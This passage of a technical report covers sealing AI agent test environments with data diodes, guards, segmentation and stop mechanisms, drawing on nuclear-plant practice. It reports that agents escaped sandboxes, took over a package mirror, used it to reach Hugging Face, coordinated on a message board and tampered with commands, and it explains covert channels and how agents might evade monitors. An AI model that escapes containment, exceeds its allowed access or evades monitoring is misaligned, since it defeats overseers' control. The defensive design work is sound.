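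A monitor can reduce the flow further by sending only codes from a fixed list. If it assigns each agent one of 256 codes every minute, it sends about 0.13 bits per second per agent. This is below the rate that the Orange Book accepts for a covert channel, although the codes for 1,000 agents together come to 133 bits per second, which is above its threshold for high capacity. A guard can check every code, and none of the agent's own sentences can reach the observers. The observers have to trust the monitor's judgement, however, so codes are more useful alongside network and host records, which let observers see when the monitor reports nothing unusual about a sandbox that has just connected to the internet.

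Delaying the feed gives reviewers time to find a problem before release, and staff time to cancel any passwords in the text, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data that leaves. How much a delay weakens monitoring depends on how quickly the agent can do harm. OpenAI's agents had been online for about three days before they broke into Hugging Face, so observers with a one-hour delay could still have prevented the breach. The same delay would have been too long for Mythos 5's malicious package, which real systems had already run by then. Some of the Anthropic runs lasted less than a day, so with a one-day delay they would have ended before observers saw anything.

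Evaluators can set different delays for different kinds of data. Heartbeats, network records and monitoring codes can pass through a guard within seconds, because software can check all their fields. The full text can go live to the isolated monitoring network, where automated monitors and cleared researchers, including those who decide whether to stop the run, read it. Extracts for anyone else can wait for review.

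It also makes access to the isolated network more important than the quality of the filter. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to consider whether people could work inside an existing network before building another cross-domain solution. An outside auditor, for example, could work at a desk in a secure room with permission to read everything there. The transcripts would then not need to pass through a guard to reach the auditor, although the auditor's notes would need to be checked before leaving the room.

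## What still has to go in: the model, software, tasks and the stop command

A diode that points out of the test environment can't bring anything into it, so staff need another route to supply the model, the software the agent will use and the tasks. They can deliver these once, before the run, and then disconnect that route, unless the model runs elsewhere, in which case its output has to come in at every step. The stop command also needs a route during the run, because staff may have to send it at any moment.

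### The model: a live connection or a copy of the weights

Layout A needs a two-way connection to the outside inference server. In August 2026, Anthropic advised evaluators to permit only this connection, keep the API keys outside, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. Nobody had effectively verified the configuration in the tests where an internet connection stayed open by mistake.

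An API key works like a password for the model. Evaluators can keep the key outside the sandbox by sending the agent's requests through a proxy that adds it. An agent that takes over the sandbox can still send requests through the proxy, but it can't copy the key and use it from another machine. Hiding the key doesn't limit which requests the API will answer, as AISI's exercise with its internal proxy showed, so the proxy should pass on only requests to the model under test.

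Anthropic also wants the tested model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the evaluation. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. An evaluation may involve thousands of runs, so a few failed escape attempts are weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, and Anthropic recommends testing at length.

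Layout B replaces the live connection with a single delivery of the weights. Staff could send them over a fast link in a few hours or carry them in on an encrypted drive. The weights are then in the same enclosure as an agent that may be practising how to break into computers. The developer also can no longer end the test simply by refusing to answer the model's requests.

An outside evaluator will often have to use layout A, because few developers will want to hand over the weights of an unreleased model. A developer that tests its own most capable model on its own premises has a much stronger reason to use layout B.

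### Software: a live mirror or a preloaded collection

OpenAI ran Artifactory partly to make package installation more reliable, and it offered a separate caching service for workloads that had to browse the web. A live mirror fetches whatever it doesn't already have, which is a weakness because an agent's request can then cause a connection to the outside.

A preloaded collection removes that connection. Staff identify the packages the tasks need and their dependencies, then download and check them and bring in a copy. The service inside offers only those packages. An agent might still find a flaw in this service and take it over, but the service would have no internet connection for the agent to use.

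The checks can include a malware scan and a "detonation chamber" (an isolated system that runs a file to see what it does), which the Australian Signals Directorate lists among common cross-domain technologies. Waiting before accepting new packages also helps. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, so a collection limited to packages at least a week old would not have included it.

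Each sandbox should have its own read-only copy of the collection. OpenAI's agents used a shared package service to post messages to each other, and agents in a sealed environment could do the same if they could all write to one service.

The drawback is that someone has to predict what the agent will need. AISI allowed internet access partly to avoid this problem. An agent without the right tool may fail a task it could do elsewhere, and the evaluators would then underestimate its abilities.

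Missing materials can also lead an agent to look for a way out, as happened at OpenAI in May, when the company unintentionally set impossible tasks. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. For a sealed test, they should confirm this inside the enclosure, because a task that works on a connected computer may depend on an unnoticed download.

OpenAI has since moved partway towards preloading. It prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a cache that specific workflows need. Other research workloads may fetch live pages through the cache, but only case by case. The safety of this arrangement depends on whether a high-risk agent can ever make the cache fetch something new.

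### Tasks and updates: a separate inward transfer

New tasks, security patches and changes to the monitors' rules can wait until no agent is running. Logiq, a consultancy, says that staff at isolated sites usually check each file against defined rules, approve it where necessary, move it by an authorised route and keep a record for auditors. A small site may use tightly controlled removable drives and a scanning station, while a larger one may use an automated cross-domain solution.

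For an agent test, staff could put the next set of tasks, packages and rule changes into one batch. After the checks, a second person would approve the batch and sign it digitally. A machine inside the enclosure would reject any batch without a valid signature. Any drive taken into the enclosure should stay there, because an agent may have written to it.

NCSC advises plant operators to use just-in-time access, which means switching a connection on only when they need it. Evaluators can go further and unplug the inward link before each run. They should also rebuild the sandboxes before reconnecting it, since a program left over from the previous run could otherwise use the link.

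A diode on the inward link prevents data from leaving by that route, even if someone forgets to disconnect the cable. GCSB notes that diodes require separate paths for incoming and outgoing data, which makes it harder for an attacker to use one path both to break in and to take data out. This benefit is lost if anything outside connects the two paths.

### How two diodes can form a two-way connection

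Suppose the evaluators get tired of predicting which packages an agent will need. They already have an outward diode for the monitoring feed and an inward one for updates, so they write a program that runs outside, reads package requests from the feed, downloads the packages and sends them in. Each diode still passes data in only one direction, but the agent can now request something from outside and receive it. This recreates the live mirror, and a flaw in the program could give the agent outbound capability, much as the flaws in Artifactory did.

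This is why NCSC warns against pairing diodes and leaving software to manage the exchange. Some vendors sell such pairs. OPSWAT's *Back-to-Back Optical Diode Solution* (2026) uses two diodes in opposite directions for applications that "require a true request-and-response communication model", which the company acknowledges a single diode can't support. Software ends each TCP connection on one side and starts a new one on the other, no internet addresses cross the link, and an administrator has to approve every data flow. Someone must insert a hardware key to change the settings.

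These measures are useful against an attacker trying to scan a network or move freely between machines. They would do much less against OpenAI's agents, which sent requests to a service they had permission to use and made it fetch the wrong things. If a customer approved package requests as a data flow, a harmful request could cross both diodes inside an approved connection.

Vendors' wording can also mislead buyers. OPSWAT's *MetaDefender Bilateral Security Gateway* (2025), a datasheet for a device that copies industrial databases, lists both "No Return Path" and a mechanism that permits data replies. An evaluator should treat any product that returns data as two-way, regardless of the mechanism.

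A two-way exchange can still be acceptable if a guard strictly checks the traffic. According to Digital Watch, NCSC's newer guidance covers calls to services in other environments. For packages, the guard could allow only names and version numbers from a fixed list. But evaluators who can write that list can usually load everything on it beforehand, which makes the exchange unnecessary.

### The Pump: a narrow reply with a limit on leaks

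In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) of the US Naval Research Laboratory looked for something between a full reply and no reply. They considered a system at a low level of secrecy, called Low, that sends messages to a more secret one, called High. Low needs acknowledgements to know which messages to send again, but they also give High a way to pass secrets down. Even an acknowledgement that contains only the word "received" can leak information, because a malicious program in High can choose when to send it.

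The Pump is a device that sits between the two systems, Low and High, and stores up to *n* messages in a buffer. When Low sends a message, the Pump stores it and acknowledges it, then delivers it to High separately. While the buffer has room, the acknowledgement takes a fixed time *O* and reveals nothing about High. Once the buffer is full, the Pump can't accept another message until High takes one, so Low can measure High's delays.

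Malicious programs on both sides could exploit this. High stops accepting messages until the buffer fills. It then sends a 0 by taking the next message after a time *τ*, or a 1 by taking it after 2*τ*. Let *N(k)* be the number of different signals that High can send in time *k*. Every signal ends in either a 0, which took *τ*, or a 1, which took 2*τ*, so

*N(k) = N(k − τ) + N(k − 2τ)*

When *τ* is 1, this is the rule that generates the Fibonacci numbers. For large *k* it gives a capacity of

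*C = (1/τ) log₂((1 + √5)/2) ≈ 0.69/τ*

bits per unit of time. High can raise this towards 1/*τ* by using more than two delays. Since *τ* can't be shorter than *O*, a buffer with no further protection could leak up to 1/*O*.

The Pump therefore adds a random delay to each acknowledgement. It sets the average delay from High's last *m* response times, so that Low gets its acknowledgements about as fast as High accepts messages. Honest users lose almost no speed, because Low could not usefully send any faster. If a malicious High stalls to fill the buffer as a signal, the average rises and all the following acknowledgements slow down too. Kang and Moskowitz set no maximum on the random delay, because High could exceed a maximum and Low would then recognise the signal with certainty.

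They put the worst-case leak at

*C = 1/(nO)*

which is *n* times smaller than before. In a made-up example where an acknowledgement takes one millisecond and the buffer holds 1,000 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 1.

This limit is a careful estimate, not a complete proof, and it assumes that the average covers at least *n* responses. Kang and Moskowitz examined three ways to exploit the Pump. For one of them, in which High signals only by shifting the average, they called a full analysis "quite complicated" and relied on a less formal argument.

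*The Pump*, by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, reports that the laboratory finished a hardware version of the pump in January 2004 and that about 60 were in use at the time of writing. The Navy had accredited it as part of a cross-domain solution. A battery let the device save undelivered messages if the power failed.

In an agent test, the Pump would suit the inward transfer better than the monitoring feed. Staff outside would be on the Low side, and the enclosure with the weights would be on the High side. Staff would learn whether each file had arrived. An agent that took over the receiving machine could leak data only very slowly to someone outside who was timing the acknowledgements.

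On the monitoring feed, the acknowledgements would go to the agent's side. They would stop if the observers' system failed and the buffer filled. Jones and Bowersox rejected data pumps for voting machines because of this kind of signal.

The Pump can't replace the connection to an outside model or a live package service either. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) states that the Pump works only for applications whose sender needs very little information back.

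### Stopping a run

Stopping is easiest in layout A. The developer can refuse to answer the model's requests, and the agent then gives no further commands. Programs it has already started will keep running, so the evaluator also has to shut down the sandbox.

In layout B, observers can see trouble in the feed but can't act through it. They have four main ways to stop the run.

| Method | What has to enter the enclosure | Time to stop | Likely failure |
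|---|---|---|---|
| On-site operator | A telephone call | Minutes, if someone is at hand | The operator is absent or decides to wait |
| Automatic monitor inside the boundary | Nothing | Before the action runs, or soon after | The monitor misses the behaviour |
| Time limit that staff must renew | A renewal at set intervals | Up to one full interval | Staff renew out of habit |
| Separate power or network cut-off | One on-off signal | Seconds | Someone connects the switch to a network the agent can reach |

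#### People and the 30-minute rule

An operator can use judgement, which helps only if the judgement is good. On June 27, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let the run continue.

OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure about an alert. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts, such as the violation of a critical security boundary. The people paged can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert on June 27 was genuine, so under this rule the responders would have been expected to pause the run.

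The two half-hours add up to a one-hour delay, which is much shorter than OpenAI's response time on July 19 but still too long for a case like Mythos 5's malicious package. The delay is less dangerous in layout B, because the agent has no connection it can use to reach outside systems.

OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task, so that responders don't have to find each run separately. Another system, still in development in August, would end an evaluation if the people paged did not respond within a short period.

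#### An automatic monitor

Anthropic uses a classifier in its own cyber evaluations to check whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, the classifier automatically blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

This suits a sealed enclosure well because the classifier can run beside the harness, out of the agent's reach, and only the alert has to leave, which a diode allows. But observers can't correct the classifier during the run. If it stops harmless work, they lose the run, and if it misses something, they need another way to intervene. Anthropic had to modify the version it uses in training so that models would have no incentive to learn to evade it.

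#### A time limit that staff must renew

With a renewable time limit, the run ends unless somebody extends it, so observers can stop it by not renewing. If the renewal interval is *T*, the run continues for at most *T* after they decide to stop, and for *T*/2 on average if they decide at a random moment (15 minutes for a 30-minute interval).

The timer also ends the run if the feed fails or the observers lose contact with the site, even if no monitor has raised an alert. OpenAI's planned automatic termination would begin only after an alert. Renewing the timer doesn't require a data link, because someone on site can press a button after the observers call. The timer should be on separate hardware, where the agent can't reset it.

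#### Cutting the power or the network

Cutting the power stops every program, including any that the agent has hidden. It also erases the computers' memory, which investigators may need, so cutting the power makes sense as a last resort. The switch should cover the sandboxes and the inference server but leave the collector and the diode running, so that the last records still get out. Keeping the diode on its own supply also meets a condition of the certified Dutch model, which is secure only if nobody on the receiving network controls its power.

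A network cut-off is less useful in layout B. It protects the observers from whatever the agent puts in the feed, but the agent keeps running inside, where they can no longer observe it. NCSC describes two ways to isolate a plant, by physically disconnecting it or by changing network rules. It warns that the second requires a secure, up-to-date device to enforce the rules, and advises operators to test their isolation plans regularly. An evaluator should likewise stop a harmless run with each method before relying on it.

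These methods have different weaknesses, so a sealed test of a highly capable agent should combine them. The monitor can act within seconds, the timer covers a loss of contact, and a person with a power switch can handle what the other two miss.

### Would diodes have blocked the OpenAI incident?

In *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout* (2026), Dutta argues that a design based on diodes "would have blocked it at every stage". Dutta is a senior product marketing manager at OPSWAT and recommends two of the company's diode products by name. SecurityInformed reported that OPSWAT bought Fend, another diode maker, in December 2024. OPSWAT would profit if AI developers accepted the argument, so the claim about each stage needs checking against OpenAI's own account.

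To prevent the escape from the sandbox, Dutta proposes a fully isolated environment with its own package registry, which receives approved software through an inward diode. This would have worked, because even if agents had taken over the registry, it would have had no route to the internet, and they could not have reached Hugging Face. An isolated registry that staff had loaded from a drive, with no diode, would have blocked the same escape. The diode lets staff add software later without opening a way out.

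For the next stage, Dutta proposes keeping the originals of sensitive data and test solutions in a protected zone and pushing only approved copies into the test environment. This stops an agent from altering the originals, but the agent can still read anything in the copies. OpenAI's agents went looking for solutions they believed were on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's diodes could have protected those systems only by keeping the agents in, which is already Dutta's first stage.

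The same is true of data theft, the last stage. Dutta writes that only inspected and approved data could leave the protected zone. The data the agents took from Hugging Face was never in a zone OpenAI controlled.

Dutta's article predates OpenAI's full report and starts its timeline on July 9, so it leaves out the agents' message board, their takeover of Artifactory in June and their attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. A diode at the outer boundary would not have prevented the messages or the takeover, and it would have protected OpenAI's other systems only if they were outside that boundary.

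The design also depends on the model running inside the enclosure, as in layout B, on staff knowing in advance which software the agents will use, and on no task requiring the live web, although some of OpenAI's workloads did. Dutta doesn't explain how observers would follow the test or stop it. If evaluators added an outward diode for a monitoring feed, they would have one diode in each direction and have to make sure that no outside program turned the agent's output into new input.

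## Dividing the test environment into layers, as industrial plants do

A diode at the outer boundary can't stop an attack from spreading within the network, so industrial plants also use segmentation. They sort their equipment into layers, allow only certain traffic between layers, and keep a buffer network between the plant and the company's offices.

### The levels of a plant

Engineers usually describe these layers with the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and colleagues at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s to show how a factory's computers fit together. Security engineers later adopted it because it shows which systems have a reason to communicate.

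| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The company-wide network and its internet connection |
| 4 | Office systems for planning, orders and billing |
| Buffer network | Copies of plant data, and gateways for outside support |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as the historian |
| 2 | Operators' screens and supervisory software |
| 1 | Controllers that read sensors and switch equipment |
| 0 | The physical process, with its sensors, pumps and valves |

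Versions differ in the details. The reference architecture from SEI ETF (2024), a US task force on energy security, groups six levels into four zones. It has separate profiles for substations, power generation, distributed energy sources and control centres.

Two systems at the same level may need different protection. A controller that shuts down a turbine in an emergency matters more than one that adjusts the lighting. IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, therefore groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and calls the controlled paths between them conduits. The standard grades protection from 1 to 4 according to the skill and resources of the attacker that a zone must withstand. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws, so a zone that holds such agents belongs near the top of that scale.

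The buffer network is often called a demilitarised zone, or DMZ. Plant and office systems can both exchange data with it, but not directly with each other. If a supplier has to maintain a machine inside the plant, NCSC recommends that the supplier log in to a gateway in the buffer network, which relays the connection. On an undivided network, a supplier with remote access to one machine might reach all the others.

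#### A temperature reading on its way out

Suppose a sensor measures the temperature of a transformer in an electrical substation. Chan and Zhou describe the first part of the reading's route. A field device reads the sensor and puts the value on a cable that it shares with the substation's other devices. A data concentrator collects the values and sends them over a leased line to the master station in the control centre, where operators can see them.

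The control centre stores the reading in its historian. A one-way link copies the historian to the buffer network, and an engineer in the office queries the copy. The engineer might combine the temperature with data from household electricity meters to predict when the transformer will be overloaded. The engineer then has to ask the operators to reduce the load, because in Chan and Zhou's diode design, feedback reaches the control system only through people.

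The lower levels still need traffic in both directions, since the master station must be able to open a circuit breaker. The plant puts its one-way link further out, where people need to see data but not control equipment. An agent test in layout B can follow the same pattern, with two-way traffic between the model and the sandbox and one-way traffic to the observers.

### What US nuclear plants have to do

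The US federal rule on cybersecurity at nuclear plants, 10 CFR 73.54, doesn't mention data diodes, though accounts of the devices sometimes state that US regulators require them. *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, as the rule is titled in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires operators to provide "high assurance" of protection against cyberattacks, up to a level of threat that another regulation defines. It covers systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with the equipment that supports them. Operators can choose the technology, but they must use defence in depth, which means overlapping protections, so that they can detect an attack, respond to it and recover.

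The one-way links come from guidance, Regulatory Guide 5.71, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in January 2010 to describe one acceptable way of meeting the rule. The NRC issued the current version, Revision 1, in February 2023 with the notice *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023).

The public draft of that revision, NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), describes five concentric levels. They are numbered in the opposite order to Purdue's, so Level 4 holds the most critical systems. Data may flow only outward from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, preferably through hardware that enforces the direction. Staff updating equipment behind a diode should make sure that the update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it in transit. The draft also states that compliance with regulatory guides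 "is not required" and that the NRC accepts other methods the operator can justify.

NRC staff approved cybersecurity plans for all operating reactors in 2010. Operators could base their plans on Regulatory Guide 5.71 or on a similar document from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry. According to NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), every operating plant has now fully implemented its plan. The NRC's statements are good evidence that the plants carried out their plans, but they don't show how many plants use diodes or how well the diodes have worked.

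Plants also had to control the portable devices that staff carry across the boundaries. NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* describes strict rules for USB drives and laptops. Staff authorise each device for a specific task, scan it for viruses and limit its movement from less secure to more secure equipment. NEI concludes that the plants are well protected from attacks like Stuxnet, malware that spread on portable drives, though this is the industry's assessment of its own work.

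In 2015 the NRC introduced a dedicated procedure for reporting cyberattacks, and no plant has ever used it. Operators have instead used the general procedures for reporting safety and security events, so the lack of reports under the dedicated procedure is weak evidence that the layers have kept attackers out.

In June 2026, the NRC proposed cutting about 19% of the security controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 to focus on safety and security over general good practice. It also proposed letting more applicants for new reactors use a newer rule, 10 CFR 73.110, which bases protections on the consequences of an attack. NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) explains that this rule accommodates reactor technologies other than the large light-water reactors covered by the older approach. Sandia National Laboratories'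 *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) similarly places systems in zones according to the importance of their functions. Designers can begin this work before the reactor is built, and an evaluator will likewise find it easiest to separate the parts of a test environment before building it.

### Guidance elsewhere and vendors' accounts

French guidance, though not a statute, leaves operators much less choice about the boundary than the American rule does. In 2013, a working group led by ANSSI sorted industrial systems into three classes. For class 3, the most critical, which includes railway switching, the group prohibited using firewalls to connect to a lower-class system or an office network and allowed only one-way technology.

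The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves more to the operator. Revision 3 of SP 800-82, its guide to securing industrial systems (September 2023), covers layered networks, buffer networks and one-way gateways as ways to separate systems. The NRC drew on an earlier version for its own controls.

NCSC and its partners describe their January 2026 principles as "goals rather than minimum requirements". They encourage one-way outbound traffic where possible. In the simplest case, a one-way protocol and network rules may be enough, but plants that face a high threat should consider hardware controls such as diodes. The principles do set a minimum for the boundaries between zones, which is fixed filters that restrict traffic by address, port and protocol.

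Case studies from the vendors Waterfall Security and Owl Cyber Defense describe other plants that send logs and turbine data out through one-way links. They show that plants can work this way, but vendors choose which customers to write about and have little reason to publish failures.

### From the agent's container to the remote researcher

The table applies the layers to a test in layout B. The sandbox is a container inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine runs on a physical host. The hosts, harness, inference server and other shared services are inside the enclosure. The monitoring zone is the isolated network that receives the full feed, and the buffer network holds only material that has passed a guard.

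| Boundary | What may cross | Direction | What a failure would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container and virtual machine | Commands and their results | Both ways | Everything else on the virtual machine, including any sensors there |
| Virtual machine and host | Commands and their results | Both ways | Other runs on the host, the host's sensors and its network connections |
| One run and another | Nothing | None | Notes, tools and passwords from other runs |
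| Sandbox and package service | Requests for listed packages, and the packages | Both ways | Other runs, and the internet if the service can reach it |
| Sandbox and harness or inference server | Commands and their results | Both ways | Control of other runs and, at worst, the model's weights |
| Enclosure and monitoring zone | The monitoring feed | Outward, through a diode | A reply to the agent if another cable bypasses the diode; the monitoring zone if the receiving software has a flaw |
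| Monitoring zone and buffer network | Alerts, counts and checked extracts | Outward, through a guard | Secrets and working attacks from the transcripts |
| Buffer network and remote researcher | Searches and answers | Both ways | The extracts in the buffer network, but no route to the agent |

The stop command needs a route separate from all of these connections. Cleared researchers who view the monitoring zone as screen images also bypass the buffer network.

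The boundaries closest to the agent have to carry traffic both ways, so they depend on software. Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, and a flaw in that core can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so the agent has another barrier to break. If each virtual machine holds only one run, an agent that takes over its virtual machine, as two did at OpenAI, still can't read another run's files.

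A layer is useful only if every route passes through it. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked direct connections, but Artifactory provided a way around them.

The buffer network, by contrast, mostly protects the transcripts from outsiders, since far more people and computers will connect to it than to the monitoring zone. An intruder who stole a remote researcher's password could read the extracts there but couldn't search the full transcripts or send anything to the agent.

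### Keeping runs apart

The NRC's draft allows systems on the same level to communicate if operators protect the traffic. Plants often need this, but in agent testing at OpenAI, communication between runs was one of the main problems. An outward diode does not prevent it, because all the runs are behind the same diode.

Older electrical substations have a comparable weakness. Their devices share a cable and usually can't check where a command came from, so an attacker who controls one device can impersonate the master station and send commands to the others. In a few experiments that Chan and Zhou mention, a circuit breaker reported that it had opened, and the master station did nothing because it hadn't sent the command. A diode outside the control centre would not have stopped these false commands.

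For this problem, NCSC recommends micro-segmentation, which restricts each device to the connections it needs. A sensor, for example, can communicate with its own controller but not with anything else in its zone. The equivalent for an agent test is to let each sandbox exchange data only with its own harness process.

The numbers show why evaluators should block connections by default. If *n* runs can all reach one another, the number of possible pairs is

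*n(n − 1)/2*

With 1,200 runs, roughly the number of agents on OpenAI's main message board, there are 719,400 pairs of runs, too many for anyone to review one by one. With a default block, administrators need to permit only 1,200 connections, one between each run and its harness process, and a program can generate and check those rules.

If all 1,200 runs can write to a single shared service, all 719,400 pairs are connected again, even though no sandbox can contact another directly. Each sandbox therefore needs its own read-only copy of the packages.

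The harness and the inference server are harder to divide, because a separate copy of a large model for each run would be very expensive. Evaluators can give each run its own harness process and login, and make sure the inference server never returns one run's text to another. The agents might still find a covert channel, such as the effect of one run's requests on another's response times, but it would be much less convenient than a message board.

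### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run inside virtual machines. These workloads have two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and the other in the computing cluster that runs it. Both limit which internal and external destinations an agent can reach. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still use, so that agents cannot use them to bypass these limits.

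Further controls are meant to prevent a sandbox or a compromised service from changing its own network rules. OpenAI is adding host sensors and tripwires, decoys that should raise an alarm when an agent touches them. The company aims to leave few or no routes out for an agent that takes over an entire cluster.

Two layers are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that each layer has a probability *p* of failing during a run, and that a fraction *β* of those failures comes from a cause that disables both layers. The probability that both fail is then approximately

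*βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

If *p* is 1% and the layers share no causes of failure, both fail in one run out of 10,000. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both fail in about 11 runs out of 10,000. These numbers are only an illustration. A shared cause could be an administrator account that controls both layers, or a flaw in software that both use. OpenAI calls its layers independent but has not published enough detail for outsiders to check this.

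Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, before the incidents it disclosed in July, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Internal services now must verify each other's identity before they communicate, and the company has retired some older configurations and shared services.

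None of this prevented the incidents disclosed in July, because they took place in an outside evaluator's environment. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A default block protects only the networks that have it, so an evaluator that tests models from several developers needs its own block, whatever the developers do on their own networks.

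After the incidents, Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and had unreleased models try to escape from the virtual machines. It also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In tests that used its sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach a forbidden outside resource. It found that models had exploited configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

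Both companies rely on virtual machines, firewalls and other software controls, and neither includes a data diode in its list of changes. A diode could add a barrier that fails for different reasons than software does, but only for traffic that doesn't need a reply.

### How much of the plants' experience applies

A plant's layers mainly protect it from outside attackers, and some of the rules make less sense when the attacker is inside. NCSC advises plants to start all connections from the inside so that outsiders find no open port to attack. In an agent test, that rule would let the sandbox, which is the untrusted side, choose when to connect and perhaps where. The harness should start the connection instead, and the sandbox should not be able to start any. Anthropic's default block on outbound traffic suits an agent test better than NCSC's rule.

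The NRC's arrangement also has one centre, where the most critical systems get the most protection. An agent test in layout B has two, because evaluators have to protect the inference server and its weights from everything else, and everything else from the sandbox. If they put the server and the sandbox in the same inner zone because both are sensitive, the agent is next to the weights. The two should be in separate zones, with a narrow connection through the harness.

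NCSC recommends that monitoring and analysis systems in industrial plants have no direct control over equipment, and that staff manage a system only from a computer they trust at least as much as the system itself. The monitoring zone reads text from an untrusted agent, so nobody should use the zone's computers to configure the hosts or the diode.

Traffic in an industrial plant is regular, so strict rules are practical. In an agent test, evaluators have to allow for unpredictable content between the model and the sandbox and in the feed that reports it, but the rules for the other connections can be nearly as strict as a plant's.

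The larger difference between plants and test environments may be how often they change. A plant can use the same equipment for decades, so its engineers can check a boundary carefully and then leave it alone. An evaluator may do thousands of runs, and each new task can bring new software and settings. Before every run, evaluators should therefore have a program try each forbidden connection and block the test if any succeeds. The program's access to the sandbox must end before the agent starts.

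Unlike a plant, an agent test can usually stop at any moment without hurting anyone, so its boundaries can block all traffic whenever a check fails, even if this ruins the run. A plant has to keep running safely, and under the NRC's draft, operators are not to apply a security control that would harm a safety function.

Plants also have some experience with insider threats. NEI describes security screening and cybersecurity training for people who work with digital equipment. An evaluator can't screen an agent in the same way, because the test is partly meant to find out how the agent behaves. Chan and Zhou make a more useful proposal for older power networks, which is to add a separate device that watches the shared cable, compares each command with an authenticated copy from the master station and neutralises any false ones. In an agent test, a sensor on the host could similarly check the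 commands that run against the harness's record. This might reveal tampering like that in the OpenAI transcripts, although the sensor would have to distinguish false commands from the many other processes that ordinary programs start.

The nuclear industry may move beyond fixed layers. NRC staff are studying whether "zero trust" designs, which verify every request wherever it comes from, could replace or strengthen the current architecture, especially in small and advanced reactors. Anthropic's identity checks between internal services follow the same idea. They would help against an outsider on the network, but an agent that controls its sandbox can use the sandbox's identity. OpenAI's agents ran their first message board with a login the company had given them, so a service also has to limit what each verified sandbox can do.

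## How isolated networks have failed in practice

Malware has entered several networks that their owners considered isolated or well protected. In the three cases below, it bypassed the main barrier. It entered a US nuclear plant's network through a supplier's private line. It reached US military networks, and probably an Iranian enrichment plant, on removable drives.

| Case | Supposed isolation | How the malware got in | Consequence | Remedy |
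|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant, January 2003 | A firewall around the company's network | A consultant's line that joined the network behind the firewall | Two monitoring systems down for about five and six hours | A list of outside connections, a second firewall and regular reviews of patches |
| US military networks, 2008 | Classified networks with almost no connection to the internet | A flash drive | Nearly 14 months of clean-up; any loss of data unclear | A 15-month ban on removable drives, better monitoring and a new command |
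| Natanz enrichment plant, 2009 to 2010 | Control systems with no internet connection | Probably a removable drive | Possibly about 1,000 broken centrifuges | Iran's measures are unclear; US officials advised other plants to install patches and disable USB drives |

### A line behind the firewall

On January 25, 2003, Slammer infected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Slammer was a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that attacked Microsoft's database software. According to OODA Loop (2003), which summarised an investigation by the news site SecurityFocus, staff believed that a firewall protected the network. They were partly right, because the company's firewall had a rule that would have stopped Slammer.

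But a consultant who supplied software to the company had a private data line that connected to the company's network behind the firewall. NRC (2003) explained in a notice to plant operators that Slammer infected a server at the consultant's firm and spread through this line to the corporate network, which was linked to the plant's network. Plant computers began to slow in the morning. By 4:50 p.m. operators had lost the display that shows the plant's main safety readings, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

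The reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in its head, and the display had an analogue backup that kept working. Slammer didn't affect the plant's control and protection functions. The NRC's rules at the time required safety-related systems to be isolated or able only to send data (OODA Loop, 2003), which may be why the worm did no more damage. Isolation partly succeeded at Davis-Besse, since the operators lost much of their view of the plant but kept control of it. Observers of an agent test could lose their view in the same way if the sensors and the collector share a network with the sandboxes, because heavy traffic from one sandbox could delay the records from all of them.

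The NRC found two main causes: the consultant's line, and the fact that the plant's computer engineers didn't know about a patch Microsoft had released more than six months earlier. In February 2002 the NRC had issued a security order warning operators about outside connections that bypass their protections, as the consultant's line did. The company's IT staff dealt with the order but didn't tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done.

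After the infection, the company required staff to document every outside connection. It installed a firewall between the corporate and plant networks and began filtering data entering the plant as strictly as data entering the company. It also set up a process for reviewing and installing patches.

### Eleven connections on average

Connections like the one at Davis-Besse appear to have been common. Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's centre for cybersecurity and communications, testified at a House hearing on May 25, 2011 that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, the department had never found an operations network that was separate from the business network. It found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011).

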